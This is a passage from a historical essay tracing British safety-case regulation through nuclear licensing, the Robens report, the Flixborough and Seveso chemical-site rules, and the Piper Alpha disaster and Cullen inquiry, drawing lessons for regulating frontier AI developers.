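The exemption lasted for decades. Fuel processing came under the Act around 1970, when it passed from the Authority to a new company, British Nuclear Fuels. The Authority lost its exemption only in the 1990s, and the atomic weapons plants followed in 1997. This is an awkward precedent to offer a government thinking about AI. Ministers exempted the Authority from licensing in 1959 partly because it was the most knowledgeable organisation, and a frontier AI company could ask for an exemption for the same reason.

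### What the inspectors asked for

Under the 1959 Act, anyone else who wanted to build or run a reactor needed a site licence from the Minister of Power. He could attach to the licence any safety conditions he thought appropriate for the reactor's siting, design, construction, operation and maintenance, and these could vary with the circumstances. Inspectors and a committee of nuclear safety experts would advise him. He would choose the committee's members after consulting the Authority, manufacturers, insurers, operators and organised labour.

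In their opening speeches, Mills and Maudling described a minister who sets conditions and inspectors who check that they are met. Neither mentioned a document in which the owner would argue that its reactor was safe.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate opened in April 1960, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Engineering companies*. It spent its first decade mostly on the Magnox reactors, Britain's first generation of civil power stations. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a corporate body could hold a licence, and it could not transfer the licence. The minister could also make an applicant notify local councils, river authorities and water companies, and then had to allow three months for their views. But the Act exempted the electricity boards, the main customers for reactors, from this requirement when they applied to build a power station.

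*Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom*, a later, undated account of how Britain licensed pressurised-water reactors, describes the technical side more fully. It says that the utility prepared the safety case and the inspectorate reviewed it in detail, advising on any changes before issuing a licence. The inspectorate worked from general principles and published no detailed rules. Above all, it insisted that the utility examine every potential fault sequence, meaning any chain of failures that might release radioactive material. If a sequence could release more than the prescribed limits, the utility had to do further work.

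The burden of proof was on the company. *Nuclear safety philosophy in the United Kingdom*, which covers the period from 1959, says it is basic to the British approach that the licensee is "wholly responsible for nuclear safety". Under the present system, the regulator considers the company's competence as well as its reactor, checking before licensing that the applicant's organisation is capable and has sufficient resources, according to the IET's guide *Legal framework of nuclear power*.

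The preliminary safety report used in this process originated with the reactors at Hartlepool, not with the Windscale fire. In the early 1970s the inspectorate stopped their construction because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board a great deal of money. The Board now had to worry that inspectors might demand changes to any half-built station. The preliminary report gave the two sides a document to argue over before construction began.

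Laurence Williams, then the chief inspector, told this story at the anniversary conference, and a regulator may be inclined to give a favourable account of standing up to a national utility. Still, the story plausibly explains why a company might want to write a safety case, since settling a disagreement on paper cost less than settling it once construction was under way.

Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?*, explains that the 1965 Act requires a nuclear plant to have a licence, and that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. An operator that let its case go out of date would be in breach of its licence. The duty to keep the case current grew over time. By 1980 the owners of the Magnox stations were planning to run them well past the 20 to 25 years that engineers had expected, which led to periodic safety reviews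 to look for the effects of ageing. Bradwell had the first review in 1987.

### Farmer's line

An inspector who wants every fault sequence examined needs a way to tell which ones are tolerable. In 1959 Maudling could say only that, according to expert information, a major disaster was "inconceivable", but he couldn't guarantee that it was impossible. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Authority, proposed drawing a line on a graph of how often a radioactive release may happen against its size. The line slopes downwards because larger releases have to be rarer. Designers can plot each fault sequence as a point, and any point above the line is unacceptable.

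Here is how one point might work, with invented figures. Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 units of radioactive iodine no more than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. (For a country with 20 reactors, that is once in 500 years.) The designers find a sequence that would release this much:

- The main cooling pump fails, which they expect once in 10 years.
- The backup pump then fails to start, which they expect one time in 200.
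- Together these give one release in 2,000 years, which is five times too often.
- A second backup that fails one time in 50 would bring the figure down to one in 100,000 years, well below the line.

The last step assumes that the two backups fail independently. If one flood could disable both, multiplying their failure probabilities would greatly understate the risk, so the inspector should ask about floods.

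Beattie (1975) used Farmer's line to work out where reactors could be built. He assumed that a reactor's safety could be made to conform to the line, calculated the highest risk to any one member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. Most of the difficulty is in assuming that the reactor conforms, because the line only sets a target and someone still has to show that the reactor meets it.

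Farmer's line is a closer British precedent for the numerical limits in AI papers than anything from the offshore industry. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sample case pairs a number of deaths with a yearly frequency, much as each point on Farmer's line pairs the size of a release with a yearly frequency. A reactor designer could at least estimate how often a pump fails from the record of other pumps, but it is much less clear where an AI developer would get the equivalent figures.

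### Why 1965 is a doubtful date

Feakins and colleagues state that the safety case was "first introduced formally" in 1965, citing only the 2009 review of the Nimrod crash. The date presumably refers to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. That Act's stated purpose was "to consolidate" the earlier Nuclear Installations Acts of 1959 and 1965, which means gathering existing law into one statute. Reactor owners had needed a licence since the 1959 Act came into force.

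Whether any year can be called the beginning depends on which of three things one is looking for.

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, an earlier paper by Habli and others, traces the explicit practice of developing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, citing Arnold. Habli also co-wrote both papers that give the date as 1965. The two dates are compatible if engineers wrote safety cases for some years before the law covered them, which seems likely enough. The earlier paper dates the conceptual basis only to the 1990s, so an AI developer who uses the modern theory of safety cases isn't borrowing it from the engineers of 1965.

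Wilkinson finds the legal duty to produce a safety case in a licence condition, but doesn't say when the condition first appeared. The minister could have imposed it on any licensee from the start, without a new Act. Wilkinson also writes that operators get their licence from HSE, which did not exist until 1975, so he is describing the system as it later became. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, on the website Human Factors 101, says instead that the regulations for chemical sites mandated the first British safety cases in 1984. That could be defended if only duties in general regulations count, not conditions in individual licences.

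It is unclear when the phrase "safety case" was first used. Mills and Maudling didn't use it when they introduced the licensing bill. It appears in the account of pressurised-water reactor licensing as the ordinary term for what a utility submits. That account probably dates from around the 1980s, when the inspectorate was reviewing the American-designed reactor proposed for Sizewell. The document that came out of the Hartlepool dispute was called a safety report. A historian who searched the archives only for "safety case" would miss that report and any earlier papers that served the same purpose under another title.

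## Flixborough, Seveso and safety reports for chemical sites

When Piper Alpha burned in July 1988, most British employers had worked under goal-setting law since the mid-1970s. The largest chemical sites also had a newer duty to write safety reports, which ministers and officials already called "safety cases". That duty did not extend to North Sea platforms. Onshore regulation had therefore moved to goals and written demonstrations before the disaster that, in the standard account, prompted the move.

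### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

Before 1974, nine Acts and more than 500 regulations governed safety at work in Britain. Parliament had added to them since the early nineteenth century, usually to address a single problem. A chemical plant might face several conflicting requirements, while hospitals and schools faced no requirements at all, and about 8 million workers had no legal protection from accidents at work. *Accidents and Apathy* (2015), by the historian Christopher Sirrs, traces how a different approach replaced this one.

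In 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a small committee to review the whole system, chaired by Lord Robens, who ran the nationalised coal industry. The committee reported in 1972 that detailed rules went out of date quickly, and that having so many of them led people to see safety as something that outside inspectors imposed on them and to take less responsibility for it themselves. It called this attitude "apathy" and considered it the most important single reason for accidents at work. It recommended one Act that would state general principles for every workplace, supported by codes of practice and guidance. Regulations, including prescriptive ones, would remain available, but the committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system".

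Parliament adopted most of this in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, passed in July 1974. Its general duties require employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and to protect other people from the risks of their work to the same standard. The older Factories Act had set minimum requirements for temperature, ventilation and the like. An employer who met all of them could now still break the law by ignoring a hazard they did not cover. Most employers had to write down a safety policy, but they did not have to argue in writing that their workplace was safe.

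### Whose philosophy it was

Sirrs used the committee's archive to find out where its ideas came from. Six months into the committee's work, its civil servants summarised the view of the Factory Inspectorate, the largest body of workplace inspectors. The Inspectorate thought that a mass of detailed law might inhibit "self-help" by industry, and the committee's final report made almost the same argument. The chief inspector also told the committee that prosecuting more employers would do harm, and Sirrs finds that the committee accepted this uncritically.

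The committee also agreed with the employers' federation, the CBI, which wanted an Act based on general duties and opposed any law that would make firms set up joint safety committees with their workers. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) wanted more inspectors and higher fines. It also wanted to keep detailed, specific laws because, it argued, general ones were harder to enforce. The committee rejected that approach as untenable.

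The history of those joint safety committees should have made Robens more cautious about relying on firms' goodwill. The government had been urging firms to set them up voluntarily since 1956, yet by 1964 the number in the largest firms had fallen. In 1966 ministers threatened to legislate, and firms responded by increasing the total by 69% over the next three years.

Labour critics thought the report would benefit bad employers. Patrick Kinnersly, in a 1973 book on workplace hazards, called the idea that employers and workers naturally shared an interest in safety "a dangerous myth". Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the report's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." The historian Mike Esbester quotes the Labour peer Lady Summerskill, who said the report would bring rejoicing to "every irresponsible employer of labour". More recently, Steve Tombs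 and David Whyte have argued that self-regulation works only while the regulator can enforce the law, so a government can undo it by cutting the regulator's budget.

These critics were a minority. The TUC and the CBI wrote jointly to the government asking for quick legislation, and both main parties supported the Act. Sirrs also thinks that critics who accuse the committee of blaming workers overlook how much it blamed managers.

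Esbester cites HSE figures showing that deaths and injuries at work have fallen by more than 75% since 1974. This doesn't settle the argument, because the death rate among factory workers had already fallen by about three quarters between the 1900s and the 1960s, under the detailed rules that Robens wanted to replace. Manufacturing has also shrunk since 1974, so fewer people do dangerous jobs. And the figures mostly count everyday injuries, so they are little help in judging the risk of explosions that happen once in a generation.

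### Flixborough and the first hazard surveys

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical factory at Flixborough, near the Humber. Williams (1992), in *Major Hazards*, describes how a badly designed modification to the plant failed and released several tonnes of hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The vapour formed a cloud, which ignited and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 outside it, and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories.

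The government presented its Health and Safety at Work bill in January 1974, five months before the Flixborough explosion, so the explosion can't have prompted the bill, although the Act dates from the same year. Williams, an HSE official, wrongly places the creation of HSE just before Flixborough. HSE did not yet exist at the time of the explosion, and the inquiry behind the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975) took place under the old Factories Act.

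Flixborough made the government take large chemical plants more seriously. Barrell's *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, written in December 1984 while he was at HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit, credits it more than any other event with creating the political will for control. As with Windscale, the accident gave force to proposals that officials had already made. The chief inspector of factories had warned about such plants in his report for 1967, and the Robens report had suggested a specialist unit to study them.

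After the explosion the new Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, as a minister told the Commons in 1975, according to Hansard (1975). The committee's first report, in 1976, proposed a strategy in three parts:

- Operators would tell the authorities about any site holding more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals.
- They would work out what could go wrong there and take suitable precautions.
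- Planners and emergency services would limit the harm from any accident that still happened, for example by keeping new housing at a distance.

The Commission published draft regulations in June 1978. A site would have to provide a notification, a hazard survey or a detailed assessment, depending on how much dangerous material it held. A hazard survey had to cover much the same topics as a later safety report, and some companies sent surveys to HSE before any law required them.

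Many of these surveys were weak. Barrell reported in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)* that some companies had relied on informal discussion among managers, while others had used fault trees, diagrams that work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some surveys listed corrosion, runaway reactions and operator error as possible causes of a serious accident but gave no further detail. Others analysed a few items in detail and dropped the rest without explanation. A significant number depended on assumptions for which the company gave no data, and HSE could check these only with disproportionate effort of its own. This was an early case of the reviewing problem that Buhl and colleagues mention.

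At first, only the duty to notify became law, in 1982 regulations that covered about 1,750 sites. HSE shelved the survey rules because the European Commission was preparing a directive on the same subject.

### Seveso and the European directive

In 1976 a runaway reaction at a chemical works in Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin. It contaminated almost 2,000 hectares of land, and more than 70,000 animals died. The accident gave the European directive its nickname, but earlier accidents had already alarmed governments. An explosion at Feyzin in France killed 17 people in 1966, and another at Beek in the Netherlands killed 14 in 1975. The directive also had a commercial motive, since its preamble warns that different national safety rules could distort competition.

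According to Williams, Britain had a major influence on the directive. He was praising his own organisation's work, but the directive does contain all three parts of the Advisory Committee's strategy.

The directive, Council of the European Communities' *The major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), created two levels of duty. A company whose work involved dangerous substances had to be able to prove to the authorities, at any time, that it had identified its major accident hazards and taken appropriate safety measures. If it held more than a specified quantity of certain substances, it also had to send the authorities a written account, which the directive calls a "notification". This had to include:

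- the substances, their quantities, and how they behaved both normally and in foreseeable abnormal conditions
- the site's location and weather, and the largest number of people who might be working there
- the parts of the plant that mattered most for safety, the conditions in which a major accident could occur, and the measures to prevent one
- emergency plans, with the names of the people who could set them in motion

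Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984. The written account became the safety report, which under the British regulations also had to include details of how the company managed safety. In December 1984 the minister, Peter Bottomley, told the Commons that companies would have to submit "a written report, or safety case" (Hansard, 1984). The term "safety case" was therefore used for a general legal duty outside nuclear power more than three years before Piper Alpha.

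A company could supply much of the information on the directive's list without arguing that its site was safe. Barrell wrote that the report also had to demonstrate that the company was exercising "the necessary degree of protection and control". Williams recalls that HSE and the industry discussed how far this requirement went, including whether companies had to quantify risks and whether they would have to fit new safety devices to old plants if the report revealed a danger.

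### Which sites the regulations covered

About 250 sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances had to write safety reports. It was less clear whether roughly 1,000 others, which held smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials, would have to write them too. Barrell included them among the sites that would, but wondered whether 1,000 more safety cases would be a good use of scarce resources. Two months later Bottomley told MPs that the regulations covered only the 250 most dangerous sites.

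The Labour opposition tried to annul the regulations in February 1985 because it thought them too weak. According to Hansard, John Prescott complained that the Advisory Committee had identified some 5,000 sites in the 1970s that needed control, while the 1982 rules had covered 1,600 and the new ones would cover 250. He said the new rules would not have covered even Flixborough. A Conservative MP, Tony Baldry, replied that the basic duty to show evidence of precautions on request applied to many more sites.

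Richard Caborn, another Labour MP, described a fire two months earlier at a Sheffield warehouse holding 70 tonnes of chemicals. The fire had closed 31 schools, and about 60 firefighters were still ill. The city's chief fire officer and planners had told him that the new regulations would not have covered the building.

Prescott also pointed out that the number of HSE field inspectors had fallen from 644 in 1979 to 537 in 1984, just as the regulations gave them more work. Tombs and Whyte later identified this weakness in self-regulation, since a regulator with too few staff can't test the claims in the reports it receives. Prescott said that HSE was also under no obligation to release confidential information from companies, so residents couldn't easily test the claims either. The motion to annul the regulations failed by 140 votes to 40.

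### A safety report compared with a licence

A company opening a new site had to send HSE its safety report at least three months before starting work. The directive required authorities to examine what they received and ask for more if necessary, but it had no step for approving the report. As Cullen later described them, the British regulations had no such step either.

Suppose a company planned to open a chlorine store on 1 July. It would have had to submit its safety report by 1 April. In May, HSE might notice that the company had assumed any leak would last only five minutes, and ask for evidence. If the company had still not given a convincing answer by 1 July, it could have opened without HSE's approval unless HSE used its separate power to prohibit dangerous work. The owner of a new nuclear reactor would have had to wait for a licence.

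The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under a licence, a regulator that hasn't finished reading delays the company. With the safety report, the company could carry on while the regulator caught up. (Planning law provided a closer equivalent to permission, and in 1984 the government was proposing to make hazardous sites obtain consent from their local planning authority.)

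Existing sites had much longer to comply. Barrell's paper gave 1 January 1989 as the deadline for their safety reports, but the regulations allowed them until 8 July 1989, the latest date the directive permitted. When Prescott objected to the extra six months, Bottomley blamed a misprint. When Piper Alpha burned in July 1988, existing chemical sites still had a year to send HSE their first full reports. Safety reports already existed by then, but the people who wanted to use them offshore had very little evidence of whether they prevented accidents.

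European governments amended the directive in 1987, after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, and again in 1988, after a warehouse fire in Switzerland. *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1994* extended the British rules to more activities to implement the directive "in full", which implies that Britain had previously done less than the directive required.

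New regulations replaced the 1984 ones in 1999. Their schedule, *Purpose and Contents of Safety Reports*, required companies to show in the report that they had put a safety management system into effect, which brought the report closer to an argument. The present rules, the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, came into force in June of that year.

### Why offshore platforms stayed outside

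The 1982 directive excluded nuclear and military sites, as well as "extraction and other mining operations", which covered oil and gas platforms. But the mining exclusion can't fully explain why Britain left platforms out, because the Council of the European Communities allowed member states to adopt stricter rules. British ministers could have required safety reports offshore in 1984.

Two features of the British system made that less likely. The Department of Energy was responsible for offshore safety, while HSE dealt with large industrial plants on land (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), so the officials who knew most about safety reports had no authority over platforms. The Advisory Committee had also defined a major hazard by the harm it could do to people beyond the site, but nearly everyone a fire on a platform could kill works on board.

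The European directive still excluded offshore platforms after Piper Alpha. While governments were revising it in 1992, Williams wrote that Britain wanted a separate directive for platforms, covering every source of major accidents, including those not involving dangerous substances.

Within Britain, the onshore rules influenced offshore safety cases more directly. Cullen recommended that the contents of an offshore safety case broadly follow those of the safety report under the 1984 regulations. Barrell, who led HSE's offshore division by 1992, had spent the early 1980s explaining to chemical companies what their safety reports should contain.

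## The Piper Alpha disaster and what the Cullen Inquiry recommended

Lord Cullen's first recommendation after Piper Alpha was that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation. The standard account is right that the disaster brought safety cases to Britain's offshore industry, but it is less accurate about what they replaced. Before 1988, platforms were already subject to a goal-setting law as well as detailed rules, and the same government department promoted and inspected the industry. Cullen recommended a new regulator and new regulations, and he kept some fixed requirements.

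### The night of 6 July 1988

The American oil company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its designers had planned it for oil and kept the most dangerous equipment away from the crew. When Occidental later added gas processing, the gas compressors ended up next to the control room.

Two pumps handled condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On the day of the disaster, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from pump A and covered the open pipe with a loosely fitted metal disc. They could not finish the job before the shift ended at 18:00. Pump A was also due for an overhaul, and each job had its own permit, a form that authorises the work and warns others not to use the equipment. The engineer wrote on the valve permit that nobody should start the pump, but he left the form in the control room without speaking to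 the man in charge.

Pump B stopped at about 21:45. The night crew found the permit for pump A's overhaul, which had barely begun, but not the one for the valve. Staff filed permits by location, and the valve was some way from the pump. The crew believed pump A was intact and started it. Gas escaped around the disc and exploded at about 22:00. The permit system and a proper handover between shifts should have prevented this. Cullen found that the permit system's failure was the primary cause of the disaster, according to legal scholar Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (2011).

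The walls around the compressors could resist fire but not an explosion, so they failed to contain the damage. The blast wrecked the control room and started an oil fire next door. The fire pumps should have started automatically, but the platform's manager had the diesel pumps switched to manual whenever divers were in the water. An earlier audit had recommended doing this only when divers were near the intakes. The electric pumps lost power. Two men set off to start the diesel pumps by hand, and nobody saw them again. Oil & Gas Journal reported that Cullen also found blocked spray heads, so working pumps might not have been enough.

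The platform's emergency shutdown should have isolated it from its fuel, but three pipelines connecting it to other installations held nearly 2,000 tonnes of high-pressure gas. The managers of two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, kept producing while they waited for orders from shore. The fire burned through the pipe carrying gas from Tartan after about 20 minutes, according to the engineering textbook *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The other two gas lines failed within the next hour. Valves on the seabed could have cut off much of this gas, and fireproofing could have protected the steel for longer. Cullen said in 2018 that management had rejected both as impractical, Energy Voice reported. A report commissioned by Occidental in 1986 had warned that nobody would be able to fight such a fire.

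Smoke blocked the way to the lifeboats and the helicopter deck. Between 70 and 80 men gathered in the canteen. They should have had a refuge that kept the smoke out and a manager trained to lead an evacuation. The alarm system had failed, and the manager never ordered them to leave. Cullen found that the manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life". The survivors climbed down ropes or jumped, a few of them from 175 feet. Around midnight the accommodation block fell into the sea.

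The disaster killed 167 people, including 165 of the 226 on board and two men in a rescue boat. Most of those whose bodies were recovered had died from inhaling smoke and gas, which helps to explain why Cullen put so much emphasis on a protected refuge.

### Offshore law before the disaster

Britain first regulated offshore safety through drilling licences. In 1964 ministers wanted to benefit from North Sea gas quickly, and Paterson describes how they copied the 1935 licence conditions for onshore drilling almost word for word. Licence holders had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code. If a company ignored the code, his only sanction seems to have been to revoke its licence. He had no power over contractors, who were not party to the licence.

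In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank, killing 13 people. The inquiry had no formal powers, because no statute covered the rig. Its members recommended a legal code "supported by credible sanctions", and pointed to American law as an example. They also warned that the industry was so large, and the evidence so complex, that generalisations could be "inapt and dangerous". Paterson points out that a detailed statutory code would consist of such generalisations.

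Parliament responded with the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, which let ministers make detailed regulations. They made eleven sets. The first dealt with matters such as registering platforms and keeping logbooks. The first substantial health and safety rules appeared in 1976, the year Piper Alpha began production, and the regulator later admitted that it had prepared them "hurriedly" and after "inadequate consultations". Regulations on fire-fighting equipment followed in 1978. The last set, in 1980, covered keeping wells under control, which one might have expected ministers to regulate first.

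While Parliament was passing the 1971 Act, the Robens committee was already preparing its case against this kind of detailed regulation. The government combined the two approaches in 1977, when it extended the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act to offshore platforms and kept the detailed regulations. Paterson calls the result untidy at best and incoherent at worst.

The disaster did not happen under a purely prescriptive regime, which is a problem for the standard account. In 1988 Occidental had to follow detailed rules on matters such as fire-fighting equipment, but it also had to meet the goal of protecting its employees so far as was reasonably practicable. It did not have to explain in writing how it was meeting that goal.

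The Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division enforced both kinds of law. It enforced the 1974 Act on HSE's behalf under an agreement between HSE and the department. It also licensed exploration and production. Piper Alpha alone produced about a tenth of the oil from Britain's part of the North Sea, so an inspector who wanted to shut it down would have been acting against his own department's main interest.

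### Carson, the Burgoyne committee and its two dissenters

Critics had described most of these weaknesses in print years before the disaster. W. G. Carson, a sociologist who had studied the factory inspectorate, published *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* in 1982. Paterson draws on Carson's work for much of the history above, including the shortcuts of 1964, the slow progress of regulations and the link between safety and licensing. He also cites Carson on how firmly the Petroleum Engineering Division held on to its safety role.

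The government had an even earlier warning. After an oil well blew out in the Norwegian sector in 1977, ministers set up the Burgoyne committee on offshore safety. It met 40 times in about a year, visited 14 sites and considered 65 written submissions, according to Hansard (1980). Its members recognised that running two kinds of law side by side was difficult, but the majority recommended keeping both and leaving the Department of Energy in sole charge.

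The committee's two trade union members, Lyons and Miller, dissented. They wrote of a "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, told the Commons that they had argued "very convincingly" against leaving safety with the department that sponsored the industry (Hansard).

Ministers followed the majority. The energy secretary said in Hansard's *Offshore Safety* (1981) that the Petroleum Engineering Division had full responsibility for offshore safety from February 1981, with the help of four experienced inspectors on loan from HSE. By the end of 1982 the government had carried out 46 of 70 recommendations in whole or in part, including the one on the department's sole responsibility (Hansard (1982)). The 1980 debate had mentioned only 62 recommendations. The total of 70 seems to count the nine parts of one recommendation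 separately.

When MPs returned to the subject in December 1990, the government said in its defence that it had followed the majority of an expert committee (Hansard (1990)). That reasonably answers the charge that ministers ignored advice, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that they should have foreseen the problem, because the same report included the dissent.

The Burgoyne dissenters warned about who should inspect platforms, and their warning would have applied equally to a regulator enforcing goals. Anyone who cites their dissent as an early argument for safety cases is reading too much into it.

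### Bad rules or bad enforcement

Cullen criticised both the rules and the people who enforced them. According to Paterson's summary of his report, Cullen thought detailed rules had encouraged companies to aim for compliance and neglect the risks specific to their workplaces. Such rules also dealt poorly with risks that arise when one part of a system affects another. Piper Alpha had several of these risks. For example, a pipe fire on one platform drew fuel from others, and a precaution for divers disabled the fire pumps.

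Cullen criticized enforcement at least as severely. Paterson reports that Cullen called the division's inspections "superficial" and thought they revealed very little about whether the platform was safe. Oil & Gas Journal reported that he also found the inspectorate understaffed.

Occidental had a permit system, and its employees often ignored it. Replacing rules with goals would not have corrected that, though a competent inspector might have noticed the problem under either kind of law. Similarly, an audit had identified the risk with the fire pumps, but the company had not acted on the recommendation.

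The danger from the gas pipelines is harder to blame on poor enforcement. Occidental was free to reject seabed valves and fireproofing, which suggests that no specific rule required them. An inspector might therefore have enforced every detailed regulation and still left the platform's worst hazard in place. He could perhaps have used the general duty to protect employees so far as was reasonably practicable, but only if he knew about the hazard and was willing to argue with the company over the cost.

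On this evidence, weak enforcement explains more of what went wrong than prescriptive rules do. A goal-setting duty had been in force for eleven years, but the regulator enforcing it was understaffed and had a conflict of interest, and the duty had not prevented the disaster. More inspectors of the same kind would not have been enough, because Cullen also found that the division's inspections were not an effective way to assess how a company managed safety. An inspector who examines only equipment could miss a bad shift handover no matter how often he visits.

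### The inquiry and its 106 recommendations

According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the government appointed Cullen a week after the disaster to establish its cause and recommend how to avoid similar accidents. The inquiry sat for 180 days and heard 260 witnesses. Most of the wreckage was on the seabed, and no senior member of the platform's management had survived. The account of the pump and the missing valve is therefore a reconstruction from witnesses and surviving documents, and the inquiry could not conclusively rule out every alternative. This uncertainty barely weakens the recommendations, because many of them concern what happened after the first explosion, which far more people witnessed.

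Cullen's report appeared in November 1990. By one classification, 37 of its 106 recommendations concerned procedures for operating equipment, 32 information for people on platforms, 25 platform design, and 12 information for the emergency services. The regulator had to carry out 57 of them, operators 40, the industry as a whole eight, and the owners of standby ships one. The safety case was the most important recommendation, but most of the report covered other subjects.

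The safety case Cullen described covered much the same ground as the ones operators write today: the company's management and equipment, the major hazards and their controls, and the refuge and means of escape. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that new platforms should not start operating until the regulator had accepted their safety cases. Owners of existing platforms would have to submit theirs as urgently as practicable (Hansard).

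Cullen's main reason was that the company running a platform has to manage its safety every day. He wrote that a regulator "cannot be expected to assume direct responsibility for the on-going ...". He wanted operators to search systematically for hazards and ways to reduce them, a process called formal safety assessment, and to estimate the risks numerically where necessary. Occidental had done no such assessment. Cullen recalled in 2018 that the company had relied on "a qualitative opinion" about the danger from its pipelines.

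A formal assessment would have made it harder for Occidental to dismiss seabed valves in private, since a regulator could have asked to see the reasoning. It would not have guaranteed that the company installed them. Occidental might have written a long, confident argument that the valves were impractical, and the regulator would then have needed the expertise and the nerve to reject it.

Barrell explained in 1992 that the offshore safety case went further than the onshore safety reports on which Cullen based its contents. Norway had separate authorities for fixed platforms and mobile rigs, so it can't have been the model for Cullen's single regulator, though it is sometimes mentioned as another model.

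Some of the ideas came from the industry. In its final submission to the inquiry, the UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), which represented 36 companies, asked for one regulator to replace four bodies. It also proposed that the authorities audit companies' management methods as well as inspect platforms, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity*. Cullen agreed that there should be one regulator and chose HSE to replace the Department of Energy. He wanted a separate HSE division to deal only with offshore safety and employ specialist inspectors. HSE took over in April 1991.

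The change of regulator was roughly the reform that Lyons and Miller had wanted a decade earlier. A summary that credits only the safety case with reforming the industry omits the change of regulator, though a government could make either change without the other.

### Goals and the fixed requirements that remained

The claim that Cullen replaced rules with goals has a solid basis. He recommended replacing four sets of regulations, which covered construction, fire-fighting, life-saving equipment and emergency procedures, with four new sets. These would mainly set goals, with non-mandatory guidance to explain them. He wanted goals to replace prescriptive rules as far as possible.

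The qualification matters, because he did not think it was possible everywhere. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, writes that Cullen addressed the choice explicitly and recommended both types of rule. Several of his other recommendations were quite specific:

- Operators should fit smoke and gas detectors for the accommodation and arrange for its ventilation to shut down, as MPs reminded ministers in Hansard (1992).
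- Everyone on board should have personal survival equipment, under recommendations 85 and 86 (Hansard's *Offshore Installations*).
- The industry should standardise its emergency status lights and alarms, and companies should coordinate their permit systems (Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*).
- Every platform had to have a temporary refuge, as Oil & Gas Journal's *New Piper B Reflects Piper A Safety Lessons* lists among the main recommendations.

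The refuge shows how the two approaches fit together. An operator could choose the walls and ventilation and argue for its choice, but it could not argue that its platform was safe enough not to need a refuge. Cullen was evidently unwilling to leave that question open after a disaster in which men waited for rescue in a room filling with smoke. Standard alarms are justified for a different reason, which is that workers who move between platforms need the same signal to mean the same thing everywhere. This is hard to achieve if each company designs the system that suits it best.

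Leveson, a critic of safety cases, argues that the duty to produce a safety case is itself a prescriptive requirement. Wilkinson replies that this is true only in a "narrow, academic sense". He is right about how companies design their platforms, since a company required to write a safety case can still choose its own engineering. But Leveson's point matters in practice because a company can produce the document without becoming any safer, which is the same weakness that Cullen saw in fixed rules.

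People in the industry described the reform in different ways soon after the report. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* reported in 1991 that the new approach was replacing rigid regulations. Mansfield (1992) expected goal-setting regulations to "supplement" the older prescriptive ones. Cullen's plans for the main regulations fit the magazine's description better, although his specific recommendations are closer to Mansfield's. The new regulations that the government introduced between 1995 and 1998 contained a good deal of detail, but Paterson thinks they still set goals on the significant issues. The AI authors who contrast flexible arguments with prescriptive standards repeat the magazine's version.

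### Labour, money and what regulators could know

Scholars disagree about why the old regime was so weak. Charles Woolfson, John Foster and Matthias Beck point to the balance of power between oil companies, workers and the state, and their account of the disaster stresses labour conflict and cost-cutting. Woolfson noted in Times Higher Education that 400 people had died in the offshore industry in 25 years, including the 167 on Piper Alpha. By that count, more than half of the deaths happened in other accidents, which supports his view that the trouble went well beyond one badly run platform. He worried that the new "safety culture" would not take root while the government was more interested in relieving companies of regulatory burdens.

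Whyte's *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (1999) makes a similar argument from a Marxist position. He argues that governments gave the industry its own safety regulator because they wanted oil extracted quickly. He adds that production was unrestrained, organised labour was relatively weak, and companies were still responding to the 1985–86 fall in oil prices. Workers who feared victimisation were also reluctant to take a full part in safety matters.

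A Glasgow University professor gave much the same description in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, writing that the oil majors had run the industry virtually on their own terms before Cullen.

The events on Piper Alpha lend this interpretation some support. Occidental had planned to shut the platform down during major building work in 1988, but decided to keep producing. The night crew restarted pump A because they would otherwise have had to stop the gas compressors. Whyte discusses Nichols and Armstrong's 1973 study of five accidents at a factory with a good reputation for safety. All five happened while workers were trying to maintain or restore production, and the explosion on Piper Alpha seems to have happened the same way.

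This evidence can't show that cost-cutting caused the particular mistakes of 6 July. A crew under no commercial pressure might also have restarted a pump it believed was intact. The price crash may have affected maintenance or staffing on Piper Alpha, but an industry-wide fall in prices doesn't explain why this platform burned and the others did not.

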